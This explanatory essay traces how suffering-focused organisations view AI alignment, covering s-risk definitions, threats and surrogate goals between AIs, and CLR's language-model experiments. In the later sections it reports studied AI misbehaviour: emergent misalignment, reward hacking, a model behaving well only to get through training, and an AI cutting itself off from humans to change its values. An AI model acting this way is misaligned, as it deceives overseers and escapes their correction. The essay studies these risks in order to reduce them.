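The change of wording began with a reader's complaint. When EAF announced its fund in November 2018, it said the fund's purpose was to address worst-case risks, or s-risks, from AI. The reader read the explanation of "s-risk" and found that the term covered an event leading to a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones. The reader thought such a future would be amazing and did not want anybody to prevent it.

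One of the fund's managers agreed that the wording was a problem. EAF was already considering a more intuitive and cooperative definition, perhaps covering only the few per cent of scenarios that account for most expected suffering. The manager added that it matters how people prevent a risk. If a small group suffers in an otherwise wonderful future, almost everyone would welcome a way to help that group, but only a few moral views would favour preventing the whole future, with all the happiness in it.

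Althaus and Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* is from 2016, but its present wording is newer. The version published by the Center on Long-Term Risk uses the same two numbers in a different example, where the event adds the unhappy beings to a future that already contains the happy ones. In the older wording, preventing the event could mean losing the happy beings too, whereas now it means only that the unhappy ones are never added. Althaus and Gloor also point out that the event is not an existential risk, since humanity would still achieve nearly all of its potential.

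The essay lists its last edit as August 2019. But in September 2019 Vollmer and colleagues wrote that they were still developing the new definition, and the essay uses a name the organisation adopted only in March 2020. Somebody must have changed at least the name after August 2019, so we can't use the listed date to tell when the definition changed.

The essay's advice did not become more favorable to work on preventing extinction. Althaus and Gloor kept their comparison with lottery tickets, and they still recommend improving the future over just ensuring there is one. The known revisions concern what counts as an s-risk, and neither the new definition nor the new example implies anything about whether aligned or unaligned AI would cause more suffering.

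Under the new definition, an s-risk has to involve a significant amount of suffering compared with the future suffering we should expect and could influence. One reader pointed out that an event can then stop being an s-risk merely because we come to expect more suffering from something else. Suppose one disaster would cause 10 units of suffering and has a 50% chance of happening, while another would cause a million units but has only a one-in-a-million chance. Expected suffering is 5 + 1 = 6 units, so the smaller disaster is clearly significant. If the chance of the larger one rises to 10%, expected suffering rises to 100,005 units and the smaller disaster makes up very little of it, although nothing about that disaster has changed.

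The same difficulty affects the example that Althaus and Gloor kept. If we should expect the equivalent of 10^30 unhappy beings in the future, another 10^25 would add only a hundred-thousandth to the total, so they would probably not count as an s-risk under the new definition.

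## The Center on Long-Term Risk since 2020: conflict between AIs and work on language models

Most of the arguments so far are about what a single powerful AI would do with the universe. From 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) concentrated on what might happen if there were several. Jesse Clifton, its executive director until January 2025, led a research agenda called *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which CLR still considers influential on its priorities. Two AIs can fight each other even if each does exactly what its own people want. If such fights could cause astronomical suffering, solving alignment would not be enough to prevent it.

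### A threat between two loyal AIs

In an invented example, North and South each have a powerful AI that faithfully serves its own people. South's AI considers demanding 40 units of resources from North and threatening, if North's AI refuses, to run simulations full of suffering minds, which people in North would hate. Carrying out the threat would do 100 units of harm by North's standards and use 10 units of South's computing power.

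South's AI doesn't know how North's will respond, but thinks there is a 70% chance that it will give in. Making the threat is therefore worth

0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25

units to South, and South's AI commits itself to making it.

Meanwhile, North's AI is choosing a policy on threats. If others expect it to give in, it estimates a 50% chance of receiving a threat and losing 40 units, an expected loss of 20. If others expect it to refuse, it estimates a 10% chance of receiving a threat and losing 100 units, an expected loss of 10. So it commits to refusing. Each AI commits before learning of the other's commitment. South's AI makes the threat, North's refuses, and the simulations run. North loses 100 units and South loses 10.

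Neither AI has acted against its people or miscalculated. South's people must be willing to make a cruel threat, and many people wouldn't be. But the threat would be useless if North's AI didn't care about suffering, so alignment with humane values is part of what makes North vulnerable. Gloor had raised the same problem in 2018, worrying that unaligned AIs might extort resources from an aligned one.

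### Why clever AIs might still fight

It seems odd that very intelligent machines would choose an outcome they all dislike. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, tried to list every way this could happen between rational agents, building on the political scientist James Fearon's explanations for war. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do.)

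One cause of conflict is private information. A country may attack because it thinks its rival will probably give up quickly, and then find itself in a long war. Another is the inability to make a binding promise. If a rival is about to become much stronger, a country may attack now because it can't trust the rival to be gentle later.

AIs might be better than governments at solving both problems. An AI could give its rival a copy of itself to inspect, or two AIs could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton gave some reasons why this might not be enough. An AI in a race may not have time to make itself easier to inspect. AIs might also become able to start a terrible war some time before they can redesign themselves. And finding out how willing a very complex civilization is to fight might require resource-intensive simulations of it.

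Even perfect honesty would not prevent what happened between North and South, where each AI committed itself before knowing what the other would do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on this problem gives the example of two AIs that each instruct a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes a while to verify what the other has done, both may lock in these incompatible demands. Each AI could promise to back down if the demands clash, but then its rival could safely demand almost everything.

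Clifton also warned that making AIs somewhat better at keeping commitments might lead to more destructive conflict, since an AI has more reason to make threats when they are credible. This is similar to the concern about near misses, in that partial progress could be worse than none.

### Threatening clouds instead of people

CLR's main proposal is for AIs to use safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. In symbols, let *p* be the agents' original strategies and *f*(*p*) the changed ones. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if

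*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*)

for every agent *i* and every *p* in the range of strategies under consideration, where *u*ᵢ is how good the result is for agent *i*. The agents don't need to agree on what a fair division would be. They only need to agree that some ways of failing to reach one are worse than others.

Surrogate goals, which Gloor came to favour, are one example. North could build its AI to treat some harmless event as if it were as bad as the suffering simulations. Clifton suggested using simulated clouds as the harmless event. South's AI can then threaten to simulate clouds, and North's AI will take this as seriously as a threat to create suffering. Suppose South loses 9 units if it simulates clouds, instead of the 10 it loses if it simulates suffering.

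| What happens after the demand for 40 units | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| North's AI gives in | −40 | +40 |
| North's AI refuses, and South's runs the suffering simulations | −100 | −10 |
| North's AI refuses, and South's simulates clouds | 0 | −9 |

If South's AI still expects North's AI to give in 70% of the time, a cloud threat is worth 25.3 units to it, slightly more than the 25 from the original threat. So it has no reason to threaten real suffering. When North's AI refuses, South's AI simulates a great many clouds, which causes no suffering.

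This works only if North's AI takes cloud threats seriously. North's people don't care about clouds, so they would want their AI to refuse cloud threats more often. South's AI knows this, and if it thinks the chance of North giving in to a cloud threat is below about 69.4%, it will do better by threatening suffering again. North therefore has very little room to cheat, or even to seem as if it might. CLR suggests compensating the threatener for this risk. If South lost only 1 unit by simulating clouds, it would still prefer the cloud threat as long as it thought North's chance of giving in was above about 63.4%.

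In another version, the two sides bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and accept its result. A suffering reducer would want the simulation to be fairly crude, since a detailed one might contain minds that suffer.

The sides might also agree only to fight less destructively. In CLR's example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a superintelligent successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep their demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will try to take over without using doomsday devices. That outcome would still be bad, but better for both of them than the use of the device.

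### Who would agree to this?

A change that benefits everyone may still fail because someone refuses to take part. If fighting becomes less destructive, each side may be tempted to demand more, as a driver with good insurance may take more risks. The other side may expect this and prefer that fighting stay destructive. The two sides might also favour different safe Pareto improvements and fail to agree on which to use.

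CLR doesn't want the arrangement to make agents demand more, but it hasn't settled exactly what this means. Suppose an AI demands 60% whether or not its rival takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the rival wouldn't. The AI isn't punishing the rival for taking part, but hoping for a less harmful conflict has still led it to demand more. CLR doesn't know whether rivals would object to this.

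In 2024, Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads this research at CLR, and his colleagues gave conditions under which every agent would choose to take part. In their version, no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in to the others' demands. The proof assumes that agents make their commitments independently and can verify how the others would have acted in different circumstances. It also assumes that agents don't expect rivals who refuse to take part to bargain harder against those who do. CLR is still investigating how far it can relax these assumptions.

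When CLR published the agenda on LessWrong in April 2026, one reader asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work all this out for themselves. According to the agenda, they probably will, but people or early AIs might first make a commitment that rules it out. Another reader thought smart agents could avoid the problem with a policy that makes threatening them unprofitable. DiGiovanni replied that a threatener may already have committed itself because it expected a different policy, as South's AI did. A third reader, who had thought a lot about the subject without finding good enough ways to make progress, asked for a list of concrete situations where safe Pareto improvements should help. The request seems reasonable, because most of the examples are about two unnamed agents dividing an unnamed resource.

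### When is alignment enough?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) considers whether aligned AIs would avoid conflict anyway, which would make special work on conflict unnecessary. An AI is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its overseers want. The analysis covers only conflict that the overseers, on reflection, would not have approved of when they deployed the AI. It excludes cases where people knowingly order their AI to start an unjustified war, because the problem there is the people giving the order.

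For intent-aligned AIs to end up in an unwanted conflict, two things have to go wrong:

- The AIs lack some ability they need in order to cooperate, or they misunderstand what their overseers want in a dispute.
- Consulting the overseers doesn't prevent the conflict.

Alignment is therefore enough to prevent conflict if the AIs bargain competently and understand the people they represent, or if they always check with those people before doing anything irreversible and get a sensible answer. Both safeguards have to fail for conflict to occur, so halving the chance of either failure halves the risk.

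An AI that wants to serve its overseers will usually have good reason to ask them before starting a war, but asking may not prevent one. A catastrophe may already have left the overseers unable to answer. The AI may have unintentionally distorted their preferences while advising them, so that they approve a war they would once have rejected. Or it may have committed itself much earlier to a design that leaves it unable to make the promises or disclosures a peaceful settlement requires.

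The people of North and South might say they approved of their AIs' gambles, which were sensible given what each AI knew. But it is harder to believe that, after reflection, they would have approved of the AIs making those commitments without first looking for something like the cloud threat.

One objection is that people could leave this research to aligned AI assistants, which may soon do it much faster. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepted that this should affect what people work on now. It recommended postponing questions that can wait and concentrating on how to use the first such assistants without locking in a disastrous commitment. One product would be a manual for overseers on which kinds of reasoning about bargaining to encourage and which to prevent.

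### Making an unaligned AI less spiteful

Alignment might also be unnecessary for making conflict less likely. Developers who failed to align their AI might still be able to influence its cruder traits, such as whether it enjoys harming its rivals, though they would probably have little control over how it reasoned about bargaining.

Suppose two AIs train together, and one can take an action that lowers its own score by 1 point and the other's by 3. Training discourages this action if the developers reward each AI for its own score, but encourages it if they keep whichever AI scores higher, because the first AI gains 2 points relative to its rival. An AI that goes through a lot of the second kind of training may develop a preference for its rivals to do badly. The developers can avoid this by not ranking the AIs against each other, even if they don't know what other goals the AIs are acquiring.

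This has to happen early, because once an AI with its own goals understands that it is in training, it may behave well just to get through it. Rewards will then reveal much less about its goals and do much less to change them. It is also unclear whether an AI that is spiteful towards one training partner would become spiteful towards everybody. Still, the remedy takes little effort, and it's hard to see how it could increase suffering.

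In 2022, the Center concluded that work on conflict between AIs could make a difference beyond what alignment research would achieve. It conceded that alignment research might still be the better way to reduce conflict, and proposed only that the field supplement that research with some work specifically on conflict.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

In its guide to s-risks, published the following year, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that solving alignment "does not appear to be sufficient or necessary" to prevent s-risks from AI.

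Alignment may not be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Aligned AIs can still fight each other, and there are older worries that malevolent people might own them or that people might create many minds without taking care of them. Alignment may also be unnecessary, because preventing the worst outcomes might require solving only parts of the problem of controlling AI. For example, developers might be able to steer an AI away from spite without making it share human values. Some s-risks also come from cruel people, who may be easier to predict and stop than a superintelligence.

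The claim that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding s-risks leaves open whether alignment makes them more or less likely. A seat belt is neither sufficient nor necessary for surviving a car crash, but it is still a good idea to wear one. The claim would be true if the chance of an s-risk were 2% with aligned AI and 4% with unaligned AI, in which case alignment would halve the risk. It would also be true if the two numbers were swapped and alignment doubled the risk.

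The guide does give reasons to think alignment helps. An unaligned AI might be especially willing to start conflicts, and solving alignment would remove that immediate danger and give people more time to think about how to settle space. But the guide expresses doubt that alignment work is robustly good, and gives no estimate of its average effect. Sotala and Gloor had recommended alignment to suffering reducers in 2017. The guide stops well short of that, but it doesn't argue against alignment either.

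### Gloor's appeal to alignment researchers

In 2023 Gloor, who had left CLR by then, published an appeal for alignment researchers to look for ways to reduce s-risks. Most people already working on this had come to it because of their moral views, and few had specialized in how modern AI systems work. But the most promising safeguards, such as Yudkowsky's idea of keeping AI designs far from the worst outcomes, seemed to require that expertise.

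Gloor acknowledged that he and his colleagues had started with the worst thing they could imagine and looked for ways it might happen, whereas most research starts with a problem and looks for a solution. Their approach makes it easy to overestimate how likely those ways are. They also had to predict events well beyond the arrival of powerful AI. Gloor answered that AIs with stable goals will keep pursuing them in all sorts of circumstances, so if we can influence what the first powerful AIs want, we can influence the distant future without predicting it in detail. He particularly wanted to avoid AIs with malevolent instincts, and AIs that bargain recklessly because they have little to lose.

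For instance, an empty universe and a human utopia are about equally bad to a paperclip maximizer because neither contains paperclips, so it risks nothing it values by threatening to destroy either.

Gloor couldn't say whether extra alignment work increases or decreases s-risks, partly because AI companies would try to align their systems even if every altruist left the field. But he no longer thought the answer mattered very much, because he expected an effect that could go either way to be smaller than the effect of work aimed directly at s-risks. People with different values could then support doing both kinds of work, which together would make successful alignment more likely and reduce s-risks overall.

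This could settle a long argument, but it depends on how likely alignment work is to do harm. Uncertainty about the direction of an effect makes the average effect smaller, but the actual effect may still be large. Suppose alignment work is equally likely to add 10 units of suffering or to prevent 10, and targeted work reliably prevents 3. The package prevents 3 units on average, but there is a 50% chance that it adds 7. Someone who cares about expected suffering should still favor the package, provided the two chances are about equal. If the chance of harm is 70%, alignment work adds 4 units on average, and the package adds 1.

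So the marginal question still matters for deciding how much targeted work the package needs. Gloor did not treat it as a reason for suffering reducers to support or oppose alignment, and recommended supplementing alignment whatever the answer was. This was partly because he wanted longtermists to divide their efforts in a way that gave some weight to each other's values. Suffering reducers were unlikely to get such an arrangement by opposing the project that most other longtermists cared about.

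### The move to language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk already included work on malevolence in its plans for 2021, and wanted to investigate how a preference for creating suffering could arise in an AI. It became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. It lists Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among its institutional donors.

In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) moved most of its research to experiments on language models. CLR wanted a reputation for expertise in at least one area, and closer relations with AI companies and other safety researchers, because it thought many of the most promising ways to reduce s-risks depended on these groups. The need for cooperation affected which subjects CLR studied in public, since it had reason to choose experiments that other researchers would find useful. CLR called this agenda "externally legible".

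Clifton stepped down in January 2025. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Tristan Cook now manages the organisation and Niels Warncke leads its experiments. The experiments are about personas, which are sets of character traits that tend to occur together in a model. The Center is mainly interested in malicious traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

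The best-known result is emergent misalignment, which Warncke helped to discover. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

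This matters for the old comparison between aligned and unaligned AI because Gloor's typical unaligned AI in 2016 was indifferent to people, whereas the model in this experiment sounded malicious after learning a narrow bad habit. If more powerful models fail in the same way, unaligned AI may be worse from a suffering-focused view than the paperclip example suggests, and nearly everyone would want to prevent that kind of failure. But a chatbot may talk about enslaving humans without having a stable goal of doing so.

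CLR then led work on a possible remedy, inoculation prompting. During training, the researchers add an instruction that asks for the trait they don't want, then remove the instruction before people use the model. Suppose every training example is in Spanish and in capital letters, and the researchers want the model to learn only the capitals. If they train it with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it learns to write in capitals but still answers English speakers in English. The instruction already makes the model more likely to answer in Spanish, so training does less to change how it answers without the instruction. In the same way, an instruction to write insecure code can stop a model from learning to be malicious in general.

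According to the annual review, Anthropic found the method effective against misalignment arising from reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. CLR has also qualified its own results, in Maxime Riché and Warncke's 2026 paper *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Conditionalization means that a model ties what it has learned to the prompt it learned it under. Removing that prompt may then remove the bad behaviour, even if the wording of the instruction had nothing to do with it. Some of the apparent benefit might come from changing the prompt, and the model might still misbehave when it sees a similar one.

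CLR also investigated whether training models on constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, makes them spiteful in other situations. The question follows directly from the 2022 argument about rankings. The annual review describes the work as unpublished and gives no result.

All of this is alignment research by any ordinary definition. CLR is choosing the parts of alignment that matter most for suffering, which is close to what Gloor advised in 2018. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026*, it has since narrowed the experiments further, to malevolent personas. Six of that summer's eight research fellows were working on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements, where limited staff time was slowing progress.

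CLR also studies whether these projects might backfire, in a third line of research it calls strategic readiness. This includes working out when the persona work and the bargaining proposals would be safe to put into practice. Here CLR is asking the marginal question again, about its own work. Much of the research isn't public, so outsiders can't check how CLR answers it.

### Testing how models bargain

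The bargaining agenda also includes experiments. CLR wants to find out whether today's models recommend commitments that would make safe Pareto improvements impossible later. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, set out how to begin and which kinds of behaviour should count as clearly bad. ("SPI" stands for safe Pareto improvement.)

The tests start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. A model might fail by endorsing an irreversible commitment without looking for alternatives, or by not suggesting a safe Pareto improvement when one would obviously help. It might also misunderstand what a safe Pareto improvement is after reading a definition, or be too confident about questions that experts still dispute. CLR will then see whether a simple change, such as giving the model good reading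 material on the subject, improves its behaviour.

CLR thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and it doesn't know how well the results of these tests on current models will apply to later ones. It also worries that training models to avoid such failures could have side effects, such as making them delay commitments that would have helped. In April 2026 it found models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, though that finding may already be out of date.

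In one of its examples, a company forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval, a rule that most alignment researchers would probably like. If a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI can never adopt a surrogate goal, and its enemies can keep threatening whatever it was built to protect. CLR suggests letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal if it can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. The company would have to word the exception carefully, because an AI that wanted to change its values would have a reason to cut itself off from humans.

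## The Center for Reducing Suffering and the view that alignment is not enough

CLR responded to the limits of alignment by studying AI systems more closely. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded, looked beyond the AI systems themselves. Baumann and Vinding think people in full control of a powerful AI might still cause vast amounts of suffering, so they also want to influence what those people value and how they settle their disagreements.

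### A striking coincidence

Baumann, who had earlier worked with EAF and FRI, gave the basic argument in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. He was willing to assume that an aligned AI is less likely to cause an s-risk than an unaligned one, but he thought it would be "a striking coincidence" if the best work for alignment were also the best work for preventing s-risks.

To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of an s-risk is 2%. A grant for alignment research would lower it to 1.99%, and a grant of the same size for research on threats between AIs would lower it to 1.95%. Both grants would help, but the second would reduce the risk by five times as much.

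Worst-case safety, as Baumann defined it, has two aims. A powerful AI should not create large amounts of suffering as a means to its goals, and its conflicts with other AIs or with people should not end terribly. The second aim means giving others no reason to create suffering to extort the AI, and making sure the AI doesn't make or carry out such threats itself. FRI's fail-safe measures were for cases where alignment fails, but worst-case safety also includes measures for a perfectly loyal AI, such as giving it a surrogate goal. Baumann expected few conflicts between this work and alignment, because designers who build a system from scratch can include both.

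One reader was not persuaded by the coincidence argument, pointing out that Google uses the same algorithms to answer very different questions. The reader argued that computer science often works like this, so a reliable method of giving an AI goals might serve suffering reducers as well as anyone else. Baumann agreed that it could, but he expected people to use the method to give AIs human values or some commercial goal. He admitted that the remaining problem might then no longer be technical.

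That admission strengthens the case for the non-technical work he recommended, including international cooperation to prevent arms races, moral advocacy, and research on AI policy and strategy. He didn't know whether such work was more valuable than technical work.

Gloor replied with the near-miss argument. Baumann was less sure that the worst failures come from attempts at alignment, because a completely misaligned AI could also come into conflict with aligned ones. Like Tomasik, he left open whether more alignment work would make a near miss more or less likely.

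Others doubt that s-risks are easier to address than alignment. A reply in Baumann's question-and-answer session on the EA Forum cited a podcast in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had said that s-risks seem less tractable. Baumann thought that if s-risk work was a mistake, the most likely reasons were that s-risks are too improbable or too distant for anyone to affect yet. He had also considered whether people trying to reduce suffering should focus on the worst futures when moderately bad ones are more likely, but hadn't reached a clear conclusion.

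### Whose values, and which ones?

Vinding objects to the premise that there is something definite to align an AI with. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?* (2018), he argued that nobody could solve the alignment problem with any precision, even in principle.

One difficulty is that people want incompatible things, so no single goal can satisfy everyone. Some philosophers think the ideal future population is zero, while many classical utilitarians want it to be enormous. Vinding thought most talk of "human-aligned" AI avoided this problem.

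The other difficulty remains even if an AI serves only one person. A brain can't hold an exact description of the world, so nobody has exact preferences about everything in it, let alone about dilemmas that haven't come up yet. Vinding compared this to asking what our ancestors ten million years ago would have wanted done about space colonization.

The point about information is weaker than it seems, because a short rule can settle any number of cases, as the rules of addition settle sums that nobody has ever worked out. "Choose whatever involves the least suffering" is such a rule, and it takes very little information to store. Vinding had better evidence in how easily people change their principles. He switched from classical to negative utilitarianism after meeting a few arguments he hadn't considered. An AI that had copied his values shortly before the switch, and kept them, would have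 gone on indefinitely pursuing goals he had given up.

But an AI can be aligned without a complete account of what people want, if it tries to do what its overseers want and asks them when it isn't sure. Vinding's conclusion is compatible with this. He still thought it worth spending money on the safety of future machines, and hoped for rough rules that reflect a compromise between people who strongly disagree. For suffering reducers, a lot then depends on how much weight the compromise gives to suffering, which is a question of politics and persuasion as well as engineering.

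### Would people do any better than a rogue AI?

Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) responds paragraph by paragraph to Gloor's essay urging altruists to focus on AI. Gloor had listed ways that an AI colonizing space might cause suffering, including war, sentient workers and simulations of evolution. Vinding replied that all of these could also happen if humans colonized space with advanced tools, which he considered far more likely than colonization by a rogue AI.

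Vinding also rejected Gloor's claim that a superintelligent AI would be indifferent to people by default. Companies build software to serve human purposes, so he was more worried about AI that serves only humans. Such an AI would share our speciesism, the habit of giving some beings less weight because of their species.

Suppose, for illustration, that human-led colonization has a 30% chance and rogue colonization a 3% chance, and that each would cause 100 units of suffering. Reducing the suffering in human-led colonization by 5% would prevent 0.30 × 100 × 5% = 1.5 expected units. The same reduction in rogue colonization would prevent 0.15 expected units.

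The argument depends mostly on these probabilities, and Vinding's reasons for them have held up poorly. He thought Gloor's reasoning justified at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI would improve itself until it could overpower civilization. He pointed out that computers already helped design computers without causing runaway growth, and he expected machines to keep overtaking people gradually, one task at a time. Since then, single general-purpose models have learned to do many of those tasks. If we make the two kinds of colonization equally likely in the example, human-led colonization loses its advantage. But Vinding's question about why we should expect people to treat digital minds well doesn't depend on the forecast.

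Gloor had another reason to focus on AI. An AI's goals might stay the same for billions of years, while anything we achieve by changing society will probably fade. Vinding doubted that an AI's goals would be so stable, citing Robin Hanson's argument that competition would change them too. Vinding added that Christianity, Islam, communism and liberalism had mattered at least as much as important inventions. They did, but all four changed a good deal as they spread, which is roughly what worried Gloor about social change.

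Vinding said he supported FRI's work on s-risks from AI but disagreed about how large a share of suffering reducers' resources it should get.

Vinding later described what he would do with the rest. Someone who expects AI to dominate the future could try to improve the society that builds it, through its values, institutions, diplomatic relations and general knowledge. In a world with many AIs, laws and norms might influence all of them at once, whereas someone who focuses on a single system may pick the wrong one. Suffering reducers could also save money and build a movement, so that they can act later, when they know more. All of this works best if AI develops gradually, as Vinding expected, because a movement that needs thirty years to change people's values will be too late if powerful AI arrives in five.

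In 2024 he applied similar reasoning to proposals for a pause in AI development. He thought it very uncertain whether any realistic pause would do good, and doubted that campaigning for one was among the best ways to reduce suffering. He considered horrific futures under human control about as urgent to prevent as those under AI control. One reader objected that he hadn't justified treating them as equal, since a superintelligence would be much more powerful than humanity and could cause suffering on a much larger scale. The objection is a good one if "human control" means a world without superintelligence, but people with a superintelligence that obeyed them would have the same power.

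### The danger of locking in present values

In July 2026 Jonathan Leighton, who writes about the ethics of extreme suffering, and David Veldran, who had recently joined CRS, published a paper on what AI policy overlooks. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, sorted the ways AI could cause suffering into three categories:

- People misuse AI, for example for repression, autonomous weapons or more efficient factory farming.
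- An uncontrolled AI has goals nobody intended and causes suffering while pursuing them, or inflicts it to make people comply.
- An uncontrolled AI has absorbed our values, but those values are flawed.

They most wanted to draw attention to the last category. An AI might correctly learn what our societies care about and then go on expanding factory farms, spreading wild animals or creating digital minds that suffer. Leighton and Veldran warned that aligning AI with present values could mean "preserving and amplifying our present moral blind spots", and even making them permanent.

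Moral failures would be worse if a powerful AI prevented people from correcting them. Slavery was once legal in much of the world, and people later abolished it. If such an AI had taken charge in 1750 and protected the values of its day from change, abolition might never have happened.

Leighton and Veldran recommended that governments and developers prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally on the basis of compassionate values. Human control addresses the lock-in, because people who can still correct an AI can change its values when their own change. But it also leaves people able to use AI for everything in the misuse category. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on that control being responsible, which brings back the problem of who decides.

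A defender of alignment can answer that no serious proponent wants to lock in today's opinions. For example, an AI built on Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would care about animals and digital minds if people would care about them after learning more and thinking for longer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that human preferences already include some concern for animals, and that an AI would act on that concern with more foresight than we do.

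### Giving every sentient being a say

Adrià Moret, an independent researcher in Barcelona, didn't think suffering reducers should rely on this. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that built it, or only the wishes of men. Most of us wouldn't accept such an arrangement, because even after long reflection the executive might not care about everybody equally. Moret argued that animals and digital minds are in the same position when an AI considers only human wishes, and that factory farming gives them more reason to worry.

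They are also easier to harm on a huge scale. Digital minds are probably easy to copy, and wild animals keep reproducing without anyone's help, whereas people in misery try to escape or resist. People can also say that something hurts, while it may be hard to tell whether an insect or a program is suffering.

Moret therefore proposed that the AI should do what all sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think under better conditions. The AI would model each mind in detail, work out what that mind would want if it understood more, and look for what the results have in common. Squirrels could be included even though they can't reflect on their values, since no human can work out their own extrapolated wishes either.

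The AI would count new beings only once they existed. Moret avoided counting them in advance because the AI could then create trillions of minds that are very easy to please and satisfy those instead of us. The beings already counted would decide whether to create more. If they mistakenly created minds that suffered, those minds would immediately have a say, and the AI would almost certainly stop the suffering. Moret concluded that s-risks caused by such an AI would become almost impossible.

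That is too confident. Even if the AI works as designed, a detailed enough model of a suffering animal might itself suffer, and Moret's procedure requires an enormous number of models. There is also the risk of a near miss, because an AI that knows what every creature wants would have more victims if the sign of its goal flipped.

The main objection, which Yudkowsky raised, is that non-human wishes may be so unlike ours that we wouldn't like the result. This is more pressing because non-humans could far outnumber us. Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. If that covers the roughly 10^18 insects alive today and each being counts equally, humans make up less than one hundred-millionth of the total. Moret thought it implausible that animals' extrapolated wishes would harm us, but he acknowledged that nobody knows what those wishes would be.

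*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns of a more immediate danger in this kind of thinking: utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. Moret's proposal isn't utilitarian in that sense, since it has the AI follow what beings want rather than create as much happiness as possible. Still, the warning suggests that many people might oppose any plan that makes humans a small minority.

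Moret argued that there are very strong reasons to prefer his proposal if both kinds of AI are possible, but that other reasons might outweigh them, so it isn't clear which one people should try to build. The charity Animal Ethics applied a less ambitious version of the idea to existing systems in *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings*. It argued that models trained on human values will mostly learn our habit of ignoring animals.

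### Changing people's minds first

Jacy Reese co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how societies come to care about more kinds of beings. In 2018 Reese tentatively ranked expanding humanity's moral circle above AI alignment, because Reese thought the far future might be very bad and didn't look very good on average, and because hardly anyone was working to widen moral concern.

Reese weighed happiness against suffering much as other effective altruists do, so Reese's view didn't depend on strongly suffering-focused ethics. The pessimism came from how Reese expected powerful beings to treat weaker ones. Powerful beings might use small or strange minds for labour, entertainment or experiments, and care little about them because they lack faces and voices.

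Reese also thought that changing values could affect a wider range of outcomes. If the worst future is worth −100, an empty universe 0, and the best future +100, better values might make a difference of up to 200, while preventing extinction makes a difference of at most 100. This comparison assumes that failed alignment would leave the universe empty. Reese knew that an unaligned AI might create a civilization instead, which is the most important case for suffering reducers, but left that possibility out to keep the argument manageable.

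Reese thought the strongest objection was that technical research might be easier than changing society. Gloor had raised another in the essay that Vinding criticized. If researchers can't give an AI the values they choose, it may not matter how good humanity's values are.

The two kinds of work therefore depend on each other. The table below gives the expected total suffering in an invented example where an unaligned AI always causes 100 units.

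| Suffering caused by an aligned AI | 40% chance of alignment | 80% chance of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 110 units (present values, on a pessimistic view) | 104 | 108 |
| 90 units (present values, on a more hopeful view) | 96 | 92 |
| 30 units (much wider moral concern) | 72 | 44 |

On the hopeful view of present values, doubling the chance of alignment from 40% to 80% prevents only 4 units of expected suffering, but it prevents 28 if people first come to care about more kinds of minds. On the pessimistic view, raising the chance of alignment makes things worse until values improve. Moral progress also does more good when alignment is likely. If it reduces the suffering in an aligned future from 90 units to 30, it prevents 24 units of expected suffering when the chance of alignment is 40%, and 48 when it is 80%.

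This supports doing both, and perhaps working on values early, since they change slowly. It doesn't show that a donation to moral advocacy moves anyone from one row to another. Reese admitted that there was little evidence on most of these questions and that people largely relied on intuition.

### Where the two centers disagree

CRS and CLR both aim mainly to prevent s-risks and want to do so cooperatively. They also have similar views on alignment work. CLR doubts that it is robustly good for reducing s-risks, while Baumann and Vinding consider its effect uncertain and expect other work to do more. Neither center campaigns against it.

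Some of the differences between CLR and CRS reflect a division of labour. CLR studies the personalities of language models and bargaining between AIs, while CRS writes more about ethics, politics and how to set priorities. But Baumann's definition of worst-case safety includes the threats CLR works on, and he wrote with David Althaus, then at CLR, about reducing the risks from malevolent people. Baumann described a good outcome as a society with some concern for all sentient beings and stable ways of reaching compromises, which CLR would presumably welcome.

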